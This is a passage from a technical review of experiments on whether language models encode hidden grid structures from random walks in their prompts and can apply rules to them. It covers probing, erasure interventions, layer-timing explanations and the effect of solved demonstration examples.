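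Unfamiliar programming languages have been much harder. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave five leading models of early 2026 the same 80 problems in different languages. The best models solved all of them in Python or JavaScript, but scores in five deliberately strange languages ranged from 0 to 11%. Unfamiliarity is probably only part of the reason. One of these languages, Brainfuck, has only eight commands, and even an expert would find long programs tedious to write in it. Newer models may do better.

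### What more context can repair

A model can depend on its training and still be learning. Any finite diary fits infinitely many patterns that disagree about tomorrow, so every learner needs some prior reason to prefer one of them. Even counting depends on a choice of what to count. On the alternating island, counting what follows each kind of day gives perfect forecasts, but counting only rainy days gives a 50% chance of rain every day. People also bring a lot of experience to a new city or game, and we still count what they pick up there as learning.

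But when a model's prior is too narrow, a longer prompt, such as one with more documentation, won't fix the problem. The transformer that Wang, Wang and colleagues trained on linear functions could only fit a better straight line when given more examples of a quadratic function. The maze model trained on 128 mazes did no better in unseen mazes after another 9,000 steps.

It is hard to tell whether a language model's prior for a structure is zero or just very small. If accuracy keeps rising with more examples, the prior probably wasn't zero. If accuracy stays flat, the model may be unable to infer the structure, or it may have inferred it and failed to use it. The prior may also cover far more worlds than appeared in training. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model could infer some unseen concepts by combining familiar content with familiar operations, such as copying or reordering. On that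 view, an invented institution with a tree-shaped chain of command and a ring-shaped rota could have a nonzero prior even if no training document described anything like it.

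## Whether the learned structure can be used for a different task

A model can continue a random walk just by repeating word pairs it has already read. To find out whether it can do more with the structure in its hidden states, an experimenter has to set a different task, or at least ask for the answer elsewhere in the text. Lepori and colleagues did both in work they presented at the Association for Computational Linguistics' annual meeting in July 2026. They tested four fairly small open-weight models: Google's Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 with 13 billion. All four are chat models, which developers have trained further to answer users' messages.

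### Checking that the structure is there

The model could fail a new task because it had never encoded the graph, so the researchers measured the encoding first. They used four-by-four and five-by-five grids, and lines of 16 and 25 words. The model read a random walk through each grid and random pairs of neighbours from each line.

One measure was the normalised Dirichlet energy, which is low when neighbouring words have similar hidden states. The other was distance correlation. For every pair of words, the researchers measured the distance between their average hidden states and the number of steps between them on the graph, then calculated the correlation between the two sets of numbers. Energy depends only on neighbouring words, while distance correlation is also higher when words far apart on the graph have very different hidden states.

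In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the correlation for the five-by-five grid rose from about 0.7 towards 0.85 as the walk grew longer. The energy was around 0.08, compared with 0.016 for a perfect flat drawing of the grid and about 0.13 for hidden states unrelated to it, since 40 of the 300 pairs of words are neighbours. The model had clearly encoded the grid, but its hidden states also varied in many ways unrelated to the grid.

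### The same walk in two places

The first experiment kept the task of predicting the next word but changed where the walk appeared. A chat model's input has marked turns for the user and the model. The model normally writes its whole turn, but an experimenter can write the start of it and let the model continue, which is called prefilling.

In the prefilled version, the user's message asked the model to continue a sequence of words, and the model's turn already contained the walk, so the next word the model wrote continued the walk. In the other version, the user's message contained the walk and asked the model to write an answer marker and then the next word. The tokens that close the user's turn and open the model's, followed by the answer marker, therefore came between the walk and the prediction.

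For each model, graph and version, the researchers chose the context length with the highest distance correlation. The chosen lengths ranged from 100 to 1,600. They then tested 1,000 random assignments of words to positions. The models reliably predicted a valid next word when the walk was prefilled, but often failed when it was in the user's message.

Lepori and colleagues considered two simple explanations and found evidence against both. The first was that the models encoded the graph less well when it was in the user's message, but both measures were nearly the same in the two versions, and any small difference favoured the user's message. The second was that the walk was too short, since Park and colleagues had found that accuracy can start to rise only after the structure has appeared. But the models still struggled with a context length of 1,500, longer than all but three of the lengths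 originally chosen for that version. Lepori and colleagues concluded that the representations were largely inert.

### Chat format or a missing world model

The prefilled version never required a world model, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show that one was missing. Its prompt ends with the current word, which is what an induction circuit needs to find what followed that word earlier.

In the other version, the last token before the prediction is the answer marker. The marker appears earlier only in the instructions, where a comma follows it, so simple copying would produce a comma. To predict a neighbour, the model must find the last word of the walk and look up what followed that word earlier. Changing the format may therefore have disabled a copying shortcut that made the prefilled version succeed.

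The chat format itself may also matter, because a chat model has learned to respond to a user's message, and a long list of unrelated words is an odd message. Lepori and colleagues based the comparison on a 2024 paper by Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank, who found that models did worse at next-word prediction when they had to delay it. Hu and Frank argue that "auxiliary task demands" mask what smaller models can do. Consistent with this, three of the four commercial reasoning models that Lepori and colleagues tested were good at predicting the next word, although their written reasoning may have helped.

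Two small changes to the prompt would help separate these explanations. The first would put neutral text between the walk and the prediction within the same turn, to test the effect of the delay separately from that of the chat format. The second would keep the walk in the user's message but repeat its last word just before the prediction. If accuracy then recovered, the models had probably been missing the cue for copying.

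The experiment is still evidence that these models do not reliably carry information from the walk to a later point in the text. But a model could have passed both versions using only a list of which words had followed which, so the test that changes the task is stronger.

### A rule on a hidden grid

Lepori and colleagues call their second task adaptive world modeling. The model reads a walk, then several examples of a rule, each pairing an input word with an output word. It then reads a final input word and must supply the output. In every example, the output is the same number of steps from the input in the same direction.

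They tested "one step down" and "two steps down" on all four graphs. On a line, "down" means towards one particular end. On the five-by-five grid they also tested a three-step rule, two steps one way and one step across, like a knight's move in chess. Most prompts contained ten rule examples. The two-step prompts for the four-by-four grid contained six, because only eight words on that grid have another word two steps below them. Each condition again used 1,000 word assignments.

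The prompt conveys the rule through examples because a walk doesn't reveal which direction on the grid is "down". The same walk would fit a rotated or mirrored grid equally well.

Matsutani and colleagues, who adapted the task, give a prompt that shows what it involves. They used names of fruit and the rule "two steps right", and the words fit this grid:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
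|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | peach | citrus | apple | strawberry |
| Row 2 | lemon | lime | cherry | fig |
| Row 3 | pear | berry | cucumber | banana |
| Row 4 | prune | plum | tomato | (not visited) |

The model's prompt contains a walk of 48 words, but not the table. The walk starts "plum, tomato, plum, prune" and ends "citrus, lime, berry". Six rule examples follow, pairing peach with apple, lime with fig, citrus with strawberry, berry with banana, prune with tomato, and lemon with cherry. The last input is "pear", and the correct output is "cucumber".

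In the walk, "pear" appears only once, with "lemon" on either side of it. The model can't copy the answer, because "pear" never appears next to "berry" or near "cucumber". A model with a map of the grid could place "pear" below "lemon" in the first column, work out from the examples that the output is always two columns to the right, and find "cucumber" there.

A model could more easily narrow the answer to two words by elimination, without using the grid. The inputs always come from the left half of this grid and the outputs from the right half, so a word that has already appeared in an example can't be the answer. The examples and the question together use 13 of the 16 words. Of the remaining three, one never appears in the walk. That leaves "cucumber" and "plum", so a guess between them would be right half the time.

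### How far guessing gets

All four models did poorly in Lepori and colleagues' version of the task, reaching about 40% accuracy on the four-by-four grid for both the one-step and the two-step rule. The chat format can't be the reason this time, because the whole prompt was in the model's own turn, as in the successful version of the first experiment. The largest Gemma model did about equally badly when the researchers moved everything into the user's message. Lengthening its context to 1,500 didn't help either.

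Even 40% is less impressive than it looks. For the one-step rule, the answer is always a neighbour of the input, so a model could pick one of the input's neighbours at random. On the line of 16 words, 15 words have another word below them. The word at the top has only one neighbour, so the guess is always right, and each of the other 14 has two. The expected accuracy is therefore

(1 + 14 × ½) / 15 = 53.3%.

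The same calculation gives 52.1% for the line of 25 words, 33.3% for the four-by-four grid and 31.2% for the five-by-five grid.

A model can do better by also using the examples. No two inputs share an output, so it can rule out any word that has already appeared as an output. The table compares the accuracy of several such strategies with the models' accuracy on the four-by-four grid. The table assumes that the walk has included every word and every pair of neighbours, and that the experimenter picks the question and examples at random.

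| How to choose the answer | One step down | Two steps down |
|---|---|---|
| Any word at random | 6% | 6% |
| Any word the examples have not ruled out | 18% | 33% |
| Any neighbour of the input | 33% | 0% |
| Any neighbour not yet used as an output | 59% | 0% |
| Accuracy of the open-weight models | about 40% | about 40% |

For the two-step rule, Matsutani and colleagues also calculate that elimination leaves three candidates, so the models did only slightly better than a program that ignores the walk. Elimination could also explain why results were relatively good on the four-by-four grid. On the five-by-five grid, ten examples of the two-step rule still leave at least 14 of the 25 words as candidates.

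In the one-step case, by contrast, the models scored 40%, well above the 18% that elimination alone would give. They were probably using something from the walk, though perhaps only which words had appeared together. They still scored well below the 59% that a simple program can get by combining neighbours with elimination.

The two-step rule on a line also has a possible shortcut, which is to copy the word two places back in the text. In a walk along a line, that word is either the current word or a word two steps away, so copying it will sometimes give the right answer. Matsutani and colleagues left lines out of their version for this reason. The shortcut would be less useful in Lepori and colleagues' experiment, where the text for a line was a list of random pairs.

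### Stating the coordinates

A model might fail the task because it can't work out the rule from the examples, even if it knows the grid. To test this, Lepori and colleagues replaced the walk with a list giving each word's coordinates, and kept the rule examples. Accuracy varied between models but was usually much higher, and some models passed 75% on the four-by-four grid for the one-step and two-step rules.

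Trouble with the rule therefore can't be the whole explanation. It may be part of the explanation, because a model that scores 75% gets a quarter of the answers wrong even when it is given the map.

Besides making the map easy to find, the list gives the model each word's coordinates. The model can learn that the first number always goes up by two, add two to the input's first number and look up the matching word. A walk only shows which words are neighbours, so the model must work out the positions and directions itself. A fairer comparison would list the neighbours, with statements such as "city is next to ink". If models failed with that list too, their difficulty would be in working out directions from neighbours, not in using a structure they had already encoded.

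Another possibility is that the models did not connect the examples with the walk. To address this, Lepori and colleagues gave them three rounds of practice on the five-by-five grid before the question. Each round had a 500-word walk and three examples of the rule, but accuracy was still poor. However, every word kept the same position throughout, so the prompt was in effect one long walk with nine examples spread through it. It gave the models no practice in applying the rule to a new arrangement of words. Matsutani and colleagues later got better results with solved examples in which the words changed places.

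### The same words in the walk and the examples

Lepori and colleagues also checked whether the hidden states of words in the rule examples kept the structure those words had in the walk. They ran 50 new prompts for each model and graph, and looked at the last and third-to-last layers. For words that appeared in both places, they calculated the normalised energy in the last part of the walk and in the examples, then divided the second figure by the first. A ratio above 1 means that the hidden states fit the graph less well in the examples. They found that the fit was worse there, and took this as further evidence that the models were not using the structure for the task.

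Their term "inert" doesn't quite fit this finding, because the model had already partly lost the structure from the words it was working with, before any failure to use it. The model may not need to retain the structure in the examples, though, since its attention heads can still attend to the same words in the walk.

If the map-like pattern is a side effect of mixing neighbouring words, it should fade in the rule examples. In a walk, the token before "city" is always part of a word next to it on the grid, but in a rule example it is formatting, such as the colon after "Input". An attention head that mixes in the previous token would therefore add information about formatting to "city" and nothing about its place on the grid.

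Some of the difference could also come from the measurement. The researchers averaged each word's hidden states over the last 50 words of the walk, where each of the 16 words appears about three times. In the examples for the two-step rule on the four-by-four grid, each word appears only once. Averages over fewer occurrences are noisier, which makes the hidden states look less like the graph. Averaging over the same number of occurrences in the walk and the examples would remove this problem.

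### From unused to inert

Lepori and colleagues call a representation inert if it plays no causal part in the response. Their experiments show that an observer could decode the graph and that the models' answers were poor. But a model can also give poor answers because it uses a representation badly. A model that answered every two-step question with a word one step away would score zero, but its answers would still depend on the graph. To tell an unused representation from a badly used one, an experimenter has to change the representation and see whether the answers change.

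Matsutani and colleagues did this with three Qwen3 models and five grid-like graphs, including one whose opposite edges join up. In the version closest to Lepori and colleagues' task, the prompt contained only one world. They erased the directions that encoded the graph from the model's representation of every word in the walk. They repeated this with new probes up to 20 times, in case other directions still encoded some of the graph, and compared the damage with that from random edits of the same size.

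Erasing the graph lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 8% on average across the 15 combinations of model and graph, while the random edits lowered it by about 16%. The random edits lowered it more in 14 of the 15 combinations. For the largest model, erasing the graph slightly raised the probability of the correct answer on three of the five graphs.

This is the most direct evidence that the models barely use the representation in this task, but the comparison has a weakness. Hidden states probably vary much less in a random direction than in the directions that encode the graph. The researchers scaled up the random edit to match the size of the graph edit, so it may have removed more than the hidden states contained in that direction and left them unlike any the model normally produces. That would exaggerate the damage from random edits and make the graph look less important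 than it is. The models also did poorly on the task to begin with, so erasing the graph could not lower their performance much.

Ransome and Kowalyshyn and colleagues found that editing hidden states in Llama-3.1-8B had much larger effects on the original task of continuing the walk. Models may therefore be able to use the same kind of representation to continue a walk, but hardly at all to apply a rule to it. But the two sets of results come from different models and different edits. A better test would erase the same directions in one model and compare the effects on both tasks.

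## Why a structure may be formed and still not reach the answer

A language model can encode a hidden grid and still do badly when it has to apply a rule to that grid. One possible reason is that the grid forms too late in the model's computation. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, runs every token through a fixed number of layers, and each layer works only with the output of the layer below. If a word's place on the grid appears only in the late layers, the early layers can't use it.

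This is true even though the walk comes before the question, because each later token starts again at the bottom layer. At each layer, its attention heads can read from earlier tokens only what those tokens contained at that same layer.

### One prompt, layer by layer

In the fruit grid described earlier, the rule is "two columns right", the question is "pear" and the answer is "cucumber". Suppose the model has 32 layers, and the words in the walk first encode their grid positions in the output of layer 26. (Park and colleagues found a rearranged ring at that layer of Llama-3.1-8B, though it may have formed earlier.) The rest of the computation might then go like this:

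- *Layers 1 to 26.* "Pear" in the question can find earlier mentions of "pear" and the words beside them, but no positions.
- *Layer 27.* "Pear" picks up its position from the walk. So do "peach" and "apple" in a rule example.
- *Layer 28.* "Apple" compares its position with that of "peach", which gives the rule.
- *Layer 29.* The last token before the answer collects the rule and the position of "pear", and works out the target position.
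- *Layer 30.* The last token finds the word in the walk at that position, "cucumber".
- *Layers 31 and 32.* The model turns this into a prediction.

The model reaches the answer with two layers to spare only if each step takes a single layer and the late layers contain attention heads that can carry out these steps. If the heads that compare positions were all in layer 12, they would run before the map had formed and so could not use it.

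### Facts that arrive too late

Questions that join two facts gave early evidence of this problem. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) tested six Llama and Pythia models on prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model must work out that John Lennon performed the song before it can recall Yoko Ono. To study failures, the researchers chose questions where the model knew both facts separately but could not combine them.

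Researchers copied hidden states into another prompt that made the model describe them in words. In Llama 3 8B, the linking name ("John Lennon" in the example) first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the final answer was right, and at layer 11.9 when it was wrong. Three other models showed a smaller gap in the same direction, and in two others the name appeared slightly earlier when the answer was wrong.

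Biran and colleagues then copied a hidden state from a later layer back into an earlier layer at the same token, and resumed the model's computation from there. This "back-patching" gave the right answer with at least one choice of layers for 32% to 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and the token. It is impractical as a repair because a 32-layer model has nearly 500 possible pairs of layers and the right pair varies. With so many attempts, some of the successes may also be luck. Back-patching also gives the model extra computation, since the copied state goes through some layers twice.

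Part of their explanation is that by the time Lennon's name is available, the remaining layers may not contain the fact about the marriage. The model learns a hidden grid from the prompt, so this explanation doesn't carry over directly. The equivalent would be that the late layers lack the attention heads needed to look things up on the grid.

*Racing Thoughts* (Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun, 2024) examines a closer case, in which the prompt determines what a word means. One prompt mentioned a fishing rod and then a bank. The model had to answer yes when asked whether the bank was a geographical feature, and no when asked separately whether it was a financial institution. In another prompt, Egypt had renamed its capital from Cairo to Beirut. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy fell sharply when up to five unrelated sentences were added to the prompt.

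The researchers describe these errors as a race in which information about the fishing rod has to reach "bank" before information from "bank" reaches the question. If the right meaning forms at "bank" too late, the model has already used the wrong one to process the question. In Gemma-2-9B, the eventual answer became readable at about layer 20. Blocking attention to the sentence about fishing lowered accuracy when done in roughly the first half of the layers, but had no effect in later layers.

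Back-patching raised accuracy here too. It did about as well when the researchers held the copied state fixed in every layer between the source and target layers, which removed the extra computation. Having the right meaning earlier was therefore probably what helped. Random noise helped only slightly, but this is a weak control because the noise was typically 1% or 5% of each number in the hidden state, probably a much smaller change than copying in a state from another layer. Some errors also can't be explained by the right meaning forming too late, because it seems not to have appeared at any layer.

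### Whether models run out of layers

Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, extend the argument to anything a model has to keep track of as it changes. Suppose each new state of the world depends on the previous state and a new event x:

sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, xₜ).

If a model computes the states one at a time, it must compute each state at least one layer above the last. After enough events, the state reaches the top layer and the model can't update it again. The model can fail long before that, because lower layers can't use a state computed in a higher one.

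Transformers can often avoid this by combining inputs in parallel instead of computing the states one at a time. To find whether a string of eight binary digits has an odd number of ones, a model can combine the digits into pairs in one layer, the pairs into fours in the next and the fours into the whole string in a third. This way, 1,024 digits need only ten layers. Mozer and colleagues also cite a proof that the depth needed to solve graph-connectivity problems grows with the logarithm of the number of nodes. A model can often look back at the prompt instead of maintaining a state.

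A grid of 16 or 25 words is tiny by this standard, and tracking a position on it is easier than most tracking problems because the grid never changes and every word in the walk names the current position. Current models therefore probably have enough layers to use the grid. It is less clear whether training has put the necessary operations in the right layers, because the proof shows that suitable weights exist but not that a model would learn them.

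### Representations that appear just before the answer

A model may also carry information about a task at many tokens, but in a form that can produce the answer at only a few. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, gave Gemma 3 models worked examples of simple tasks, such as finding antonyms. They then copied the hidden state at the colon just before the answer into a prompt with no examples. This was often enough to make the model do the task. States from other formatting tokens rarely had this effect, although a probe could tell from almost any of them which of 14 tasks the prompt contained.

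Lepori and colleagues found that words in the rule examples partly lose the grid structure, but a model could assemble the part of the grid it needs at the token before the answer. To rule this out, experimenters would have to look for the target position at that token.

The comparison is loose, since the models knew about antonyms from training. The copied state did worse on two tasks that involved counting colours or fruits in a short list, where it recovered less than half of the accuracy the model reached with 32 examples. Li, Campbell and colleagues suggest that counting may need intermediate steps that don't fit into one hidden state at one layer. Applying a rule to a grid may well be more like counting than like finding antonyms.

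### Running the same layers again

If late results can't reach early layers, developers could build looped models, which run one block of layers several times for each token. On the second pass, the same attention heads can use what the first pass computed for the words in the walk when processing the words in the question. Looping is therefore a little like built-in back-patching. It doesn't remove the limit, though. Mozer and colleagues point out that each pass in effect adds another set of layers on top of the last, so the state still moves upwards and eventually runs out of layers.

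*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Ferdinand Kapl and colleagues, October 2026) compares three designs at about 3 billion parameters. The ordinary model had 36 separate layers. The looped model had 28 layers and ran the middle eight twice, for 36 steps in total. The "depth-grown" model began training with four layers and repeatedly duplicated its middle four until it had 36, and the copies then trained separately.

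Both alternatives improved more than the ordinary model as the context grew, although they predicted the earliest words less well. On mathematics word problems with eight worked examples, the depth-grown model ended about 7% ahead, while the looped model's lead almost disappeared. Small versions trained on strings from finite automata also predicted strings from new automata more accurately. This shows better learning of an unfamiliar system from context, but the test measured only how well the models predicted which symbols may come next.

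Kapl and colleagues also ran graph tracing on three-by-three and four-by-four grids. They tested models of about 360 million, 1.7 billion and 3 billion parameters, with up to 2,048 words of context for the two smaller sizes and 4,096 for the largest. They plotted the usual score for each size and context length. Copying can raise this score, so even a clear gain wouldn't show that a model could use the grid for anything else. The looped and depth-grown models may simply be better at copying. When the researchers disabled a large enough share of the strongest induction heads, these models lost more of their ability to learn from examples than the ordinary model did.

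The evidence so far is that reusing layers improves language models' prediction from context, but nobody seems to have given these models a rule to apply to a hidden grid.

*Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) trained small looped transformers to find the node eight steps from the start of a graph in which each node led to exactly one other. The models settled on an answer and kept it when run for extra loops. One model was trained with only six loops, so it can't have taken the eight steps one per loop. This suggests looping can help a model use a graph over several steps, but the input stated the graph outright and the models were trained on exactly this task.

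In *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026), repeated layers helped models track a state over longer sequences than those in training, while larger transformers of fixed depth improved less. The improvement depended on a suitable format for the operations, and accuracy still approached chance on much longer sequences.

### Finding facts by order of mention

The failures might instead come from how models look things up in a prompt. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, gave models short lists of facts such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear." Zhou measured how the hidden state at the end of the prompt changed when the question switched from Alice to Bob, and averaged this change over many lists. The resulting vector seemed to represent "the second fact", whatever that fact was.

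Zhou added such vectors to the hidden state on new lists of four facts, with new names and foods, and left the question unchanged. Qwen2.5-7B then answered from the fact the vector indicated in 84% of cases, Gemma-3-4B in 54% and Llama-3.1-8B in 36%. Random vectors of the same length almost never had this effect. The vectors represented a fact's position in the list rather than a person's. When Alice and Bob shared the first fact and Carol, the third person, was in the second, the hidden state for a question about Carol nearly always matched "second".

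Zhou didn't test hidden grids, but this could explain why models do much better with a list of coordinates than with a walk. The list gives the model a single fact to find for each word. If so, the model fails with a walk because the prompt contains no such fact, and the grid in its hidden states has little to do with the failure.

The evidence comes from simple lists and short paragraphs, and in the paragraphs the vectors worked in only 14% to 45% of cases. The account also has a timing problem. When Zhou added the vector at one layer of Gemma, it determined the answer in 44% of cases, but at the next layer it never did. Retrieval by order of mention and late arrival could therefore both contribute.

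### Experiments that could separate the two

One test would be to replace the walk with the list of neighbours suggested earlier and shuffle its sentences. Zhou found that the first fact in a list was the easiest to reach and those in the middle were harder. If models depend on order of mention, accuracy on the grid should likewise be highest when the crucial sentence comes first and lower when it is in the middle. If the problem is late arrival, accuracy should depend more on how many steps the model has to work out. Position effects alone wouldn't distinguish these explanations, because the position of the crucial sentence also mattered in *Racing Thoughts*. Adding Zhou's vectors after the shuffle would also help, by showing whether they still select a sentence by its place in the list.

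A more direct test would be to back-patch the walk, which means copying the late hidden states of its words into early layers and holding them fixed. If the model then got clearly better at the "two steps down" rule, that would be strong evidence that the structure normally forms too late for the model to use. Copying states from a shuffled walk would be a good control. Lepori and colleagues suggest that making the structure available to earlier layers might partly solve the problem, but they did not try it. A lack of improvement would be harder to interpret, because the grid might be only a by-product of mixing neighbouring words, in a form that no layer can use as a map.

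A shortage of layers may not be the whole explanation, because the solved examples that improved results for Matsutani and colleagues gave the models no extra layers.

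## What solved examples from other worlds change

Matsutani and colleagues improved models' performance on the hidden-grid task by changing only the prompt. They put complete solved cases, called demonstration worlds, before the question. Each has its own walk and rule examples, and puts the words in different positions.

### One solved world

One of their prompts puts this world before the fruit grid described earlier:

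| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | pineapple | raspberry | strawberry | olive |
| Row 2 | banana | grape | mango | avocado |
| Row 3 | lime | tomato | cucumber | date |
| Row 4 | prune | pear | apple | berry |

The model reads a walk through this world, six rule examples (among them "pear" with "berry"), and a solved question, "prune" with "apple". It then reads the second walk, its six rule examples, and the unsolved question about "pear".

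The rule is "two columns right" in both worlds, but most of the words they share are in different places. "Pear" leads to "berry" in the first world and to "cucumber" in the second, so a model that copied the earlier pair would get the question wrong. Lepori and colleagues had kept every word in the same place in the practice rounds they tried.

A rule example shows the direction and length of the move within one world, while a demonstration world shows the whole task, from the walk to the answer. Matsutani and colleagues varied the number of demonstration worlds from 0 to 32 and kept the number of rule examples in each world fixed, at between three and ten depending on the graph.

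The main tests used Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, in versions without chat training. The five graphs were three grids with square cells (4×4, 5×5 and 3×5), a 4×4 triangular grid, and a 4×4 torus, which is a grid whose opposite edges join. Each graph had 300 questions, which stayed the same however many demonstration worlds came first. The researchers dropped any question whose answer appeared exactly two places before or after the input word in the walk, so the models could not answer by copying a word from that distance.

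Demonstration worlds improved accuracy for all three Qwen3 models on all five graphs, although each additional world helped less. The same happened with Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-4-12B, Ministral-3-8B and three commercial models. The Qwen3 models improved even when every demonstration world used a different kind of graph from the question, so they can't have been simply copying the shape of the question's graph from the demonstrations.

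### Candidate elimination

A less interesting way to improve on this task is the elimination described earlier. On a four-by-four grid, the rule "two columns right" sorts the 16 words into eight pairs. Six rule examples and the question use 13 words, which leaves the answer and one unused pair. A model that guesses at random among these three words will be right 33% of the time.

Lepori and colleagues' models did only slightly better on this grid, at 40%. Even 33% is a little low as a baseline for the newer experiment, because Matsutani and colleagues made sure that the answer appeared in the walk, while a short walk can miss one of the other two words, as it did in the fruit example.

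Demonstration worlds could teach a model this trick. In every solved question on the four-by-four grid, the answer is a word from the walk that the rule examples did not use, and a model could pick up that pattern without any map. To measure how much it mattered, Matsutani and colleagues split accuracy into two factors:

accuracy = P(picks one of the three) × P(right | picks one of the three).

A model guessing among all 16 words scores 3/16 × 1/3, or about 6%. One that eliminates perfectly but otherwise guesses scores 1 × 1/3, or about 33%. Across seven models and two four-by-four graphs, the first factor rose with the number of demonstration worlds, and the second rose above one third. The second increase was modest for Llama-3.2-3B and large for the commercial models. Matsutani and colleagues conclude that elimination explains much of the improvement, but not all of it.

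They also shuffled the walk in the question's own world, which destroys the graph but doesn't affect elimination. Shuffling made little difference for the Qwen3 models, so most of what these models gained from the demonstration worlds depended little on the grid.

Three other changes to the prompt also lowered accuracy substantially. Removing the walks from the demonstration worlds did the least damage, replacing the outputs in their rule examples with random words did more, and removing the rule examples altogether did the most. Matsutani and colleagues infer that the models need both the walks and matching rule examples. But each change also removes or weakens the evidence that the answer can be found by elimination. Without a walk, a demonstration world does not show that the answer is one of the walk's unused words. Random outputs can repeat words, so the fact that a word is unused is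 little evidence that it is the answer. These controls therefore can't distinguish a model that learned to read the map from one that learned to eliminate used words.

### Commercial models without written reasoning

The best evidence that demonstration worlds do more than teach elimination comes from the commercial models GPT-6.1 Terra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.7 Plus. Terra is one of OpenAI's cheaper models. It is half the price of GPT-6.1 Sol per token, and OpenAI still recommends Sol or GPT-6 Astra for the most complex coding, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026).

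All three can write out intermediate steps before answering, so the researchers tried to prevent this. They listed the allowed words, asked for exactly one of them with no explanation, and capped the response at 16 tokens. They also set the reasoning level to "low" for Gemini and "none" for the other two.

With 32 demonstration worlds, GPT-6.1 Terra passed 80% accuracy. Shuffling the walk in the question clearly lowered the commercial models' scores, but not the Qwen3 models'. The commercial models were therefore using the order of the words in the walk, even though they had almost no room to write out their reasoning.

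They may not have been using a map, though. Suppose a program looks up which words are neighbours of the input's neighbours, ignores direction, and picks one that the rule examples have not used. On the four-by-four grid there are 56 equally likely combinations of a question and an unused pair. In 36 of them, the answer is the only unused word two steps from the input. In 14 there are two such words, and in 6 there are three. If the walk has shown every pair of neighbours, the program's expected accuracy is

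(36 + 14/2 + 6/3) / 56 = 80%.

| Strategy on the four-by-four grid | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| Any word | 6% |
| Any word the rule examples have not used | 33% |
| Any unused word two steps from the input, in any direction | 80% |
| The word two columns right, on a complete map | 100% |

Like the commercial models, this program would do much worse with a shuffled walk. It does more than repeat pairs, because it has to join two steps from different parts of the walk, but it needs only a list of neighbours. It would also do much worse on the five-by-five grid, where the rule examples eliminate fewer words, so high accuracy there would be better evidence of a map.

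The torus has its own shortcut. It is four columns wide, so moving two columns right twice leads back to the start. This means that if "lime" leads to "fig", "fig" leads to "lime". If the experimenter picks six rule examples at random from the 15 other pairs, they will include the reverse of the question 40% of the time, and the model can get the answer by reversing that example.

The commercial results are still impressive, because the models in the earlier experiments mostly failed to combine two steps from a jumbled list of fruit in a single short answer.

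### The same map in a different place

Matsutani and colleagues looked inside the open models to find out what the demonstration worlds changed. They took the hidden states of the words in the question's walk, averaged them for each word, and trained a linear probe to reduce each average to two numbers. (For the torus it was four, because each of its two coordinates runs in a circle.) If u and v are two words and z is a word's reduced position, the probe gives the probability that they are neighbours as

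P(neighbours) = σ(β − ‖z_u − z_v‖²).

Here σ is the S-shaped function used earlier and β is a learned number. The probe assigns two words a higher probability of being neighbours the closer they are in its plane. Its score is the chance that it ranks a random pair of neighbours above a random pair of non-neighbours, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

The researchers then measured whether probes trained with different numbers of demonstration worlds had found the same plane. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two principal angles between the planes,

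overlap = (cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂) / 2.

The overlap is 1 for identical planes and 0 when every direction in one plane is at right angles to every direction in the other. The floor and wall of a room have an overlap of 0.5, because they share the line where they meet (θ₁ = 0°) and are otherwise at right angles (θ₂ = 90°).

The table gives averages for the smallest Qwen3 model on the four-by-four grid, over five repetitions with different random seeds.

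| | Layer 4 | Layer 20 | Layer 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe score with no demonstration worlds | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Probe score with 16 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Probe trained with none, tested with 16 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Overlap between none and 16 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Overlap between 16 and 32 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.88 |

The demonstration worlds did not improve the model's map. The graph was about as easy to read with 16 of them as with none, and the distances between words kept roughly the same proportions. But in the later layers the map moved to a largely different plane, so a probe trained without demonstration worlds read it poorly. The map moved much less between 16 and 32 demonstration worlds, and the high overlap between those two planes makes it unlikely that the low overlap with the plane for zero is just noise in the probes.

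Matsutani and colleagues propose that later steps can read the map more easily from the new plane. They also measured how far the average hidden state moved, and found that it moved nearly at right angles to the map's plane. This is weak evidence by itself, because in a space of 2,560 dimensions a random direction is typically about 88 degrees from any given plane. The researchers therefore also rely on the overlap and on the transfer between probes.

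The map's move may help the model answer, or it may only accompany a longer prompt. Several hundred extra words before a question could well shift hidden states, whatever the words were. A useful control would repeat the measurement with demonstration worlds that contain only walks, which were the least helpful kind. If the map moved just as far, its move could not explain the better answers.

The probe may also be detecting something simpler than a map. Matsutani and colleagues compared it with a probe trained on random noise, which scored about 0.5. A baseline built by mixing neighbours would be more informative than noise, because mixing also brings neighbours closer together.

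*Emergent Structured Representations Support* (2026) found a more stable structure than the grid experiment did. Models saw a few examples of descriptions paired with concepts and had to infer the concept for a new description. They formed a shared subspace in their middle-to-late layers, and its internal relations persisted when the examples changed. Interventions showed that the subspace helped produce the answers. The two findings are compatible, since the plane in the grid experiment also became stable once a prompt had plenty of demonstration worlds. But concepts like those in the description task are familiar from training, so a model may already have a regular place for them.

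### Erasing the map

To test whether the relocated map affects the answers, Matsutani and colleagues used the erasure described earlier. For each word in the question's walk, with hidden state h, they made the edit

h ← h − Π(h − h̄),

where h̄ is the average over all the words and Π keeps only the part that lies in the probe's plane. After the edit, every word sits at the same point in that plane. They did this at every layer, for 20 rounds.

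As before, they compared erasing the map with an equally large edit in random directions, all at right angles to the map. They tested the damage from erasing the map minus the damage from the random edit, and how this difference changes between 0 and 16 demonstration worlds.

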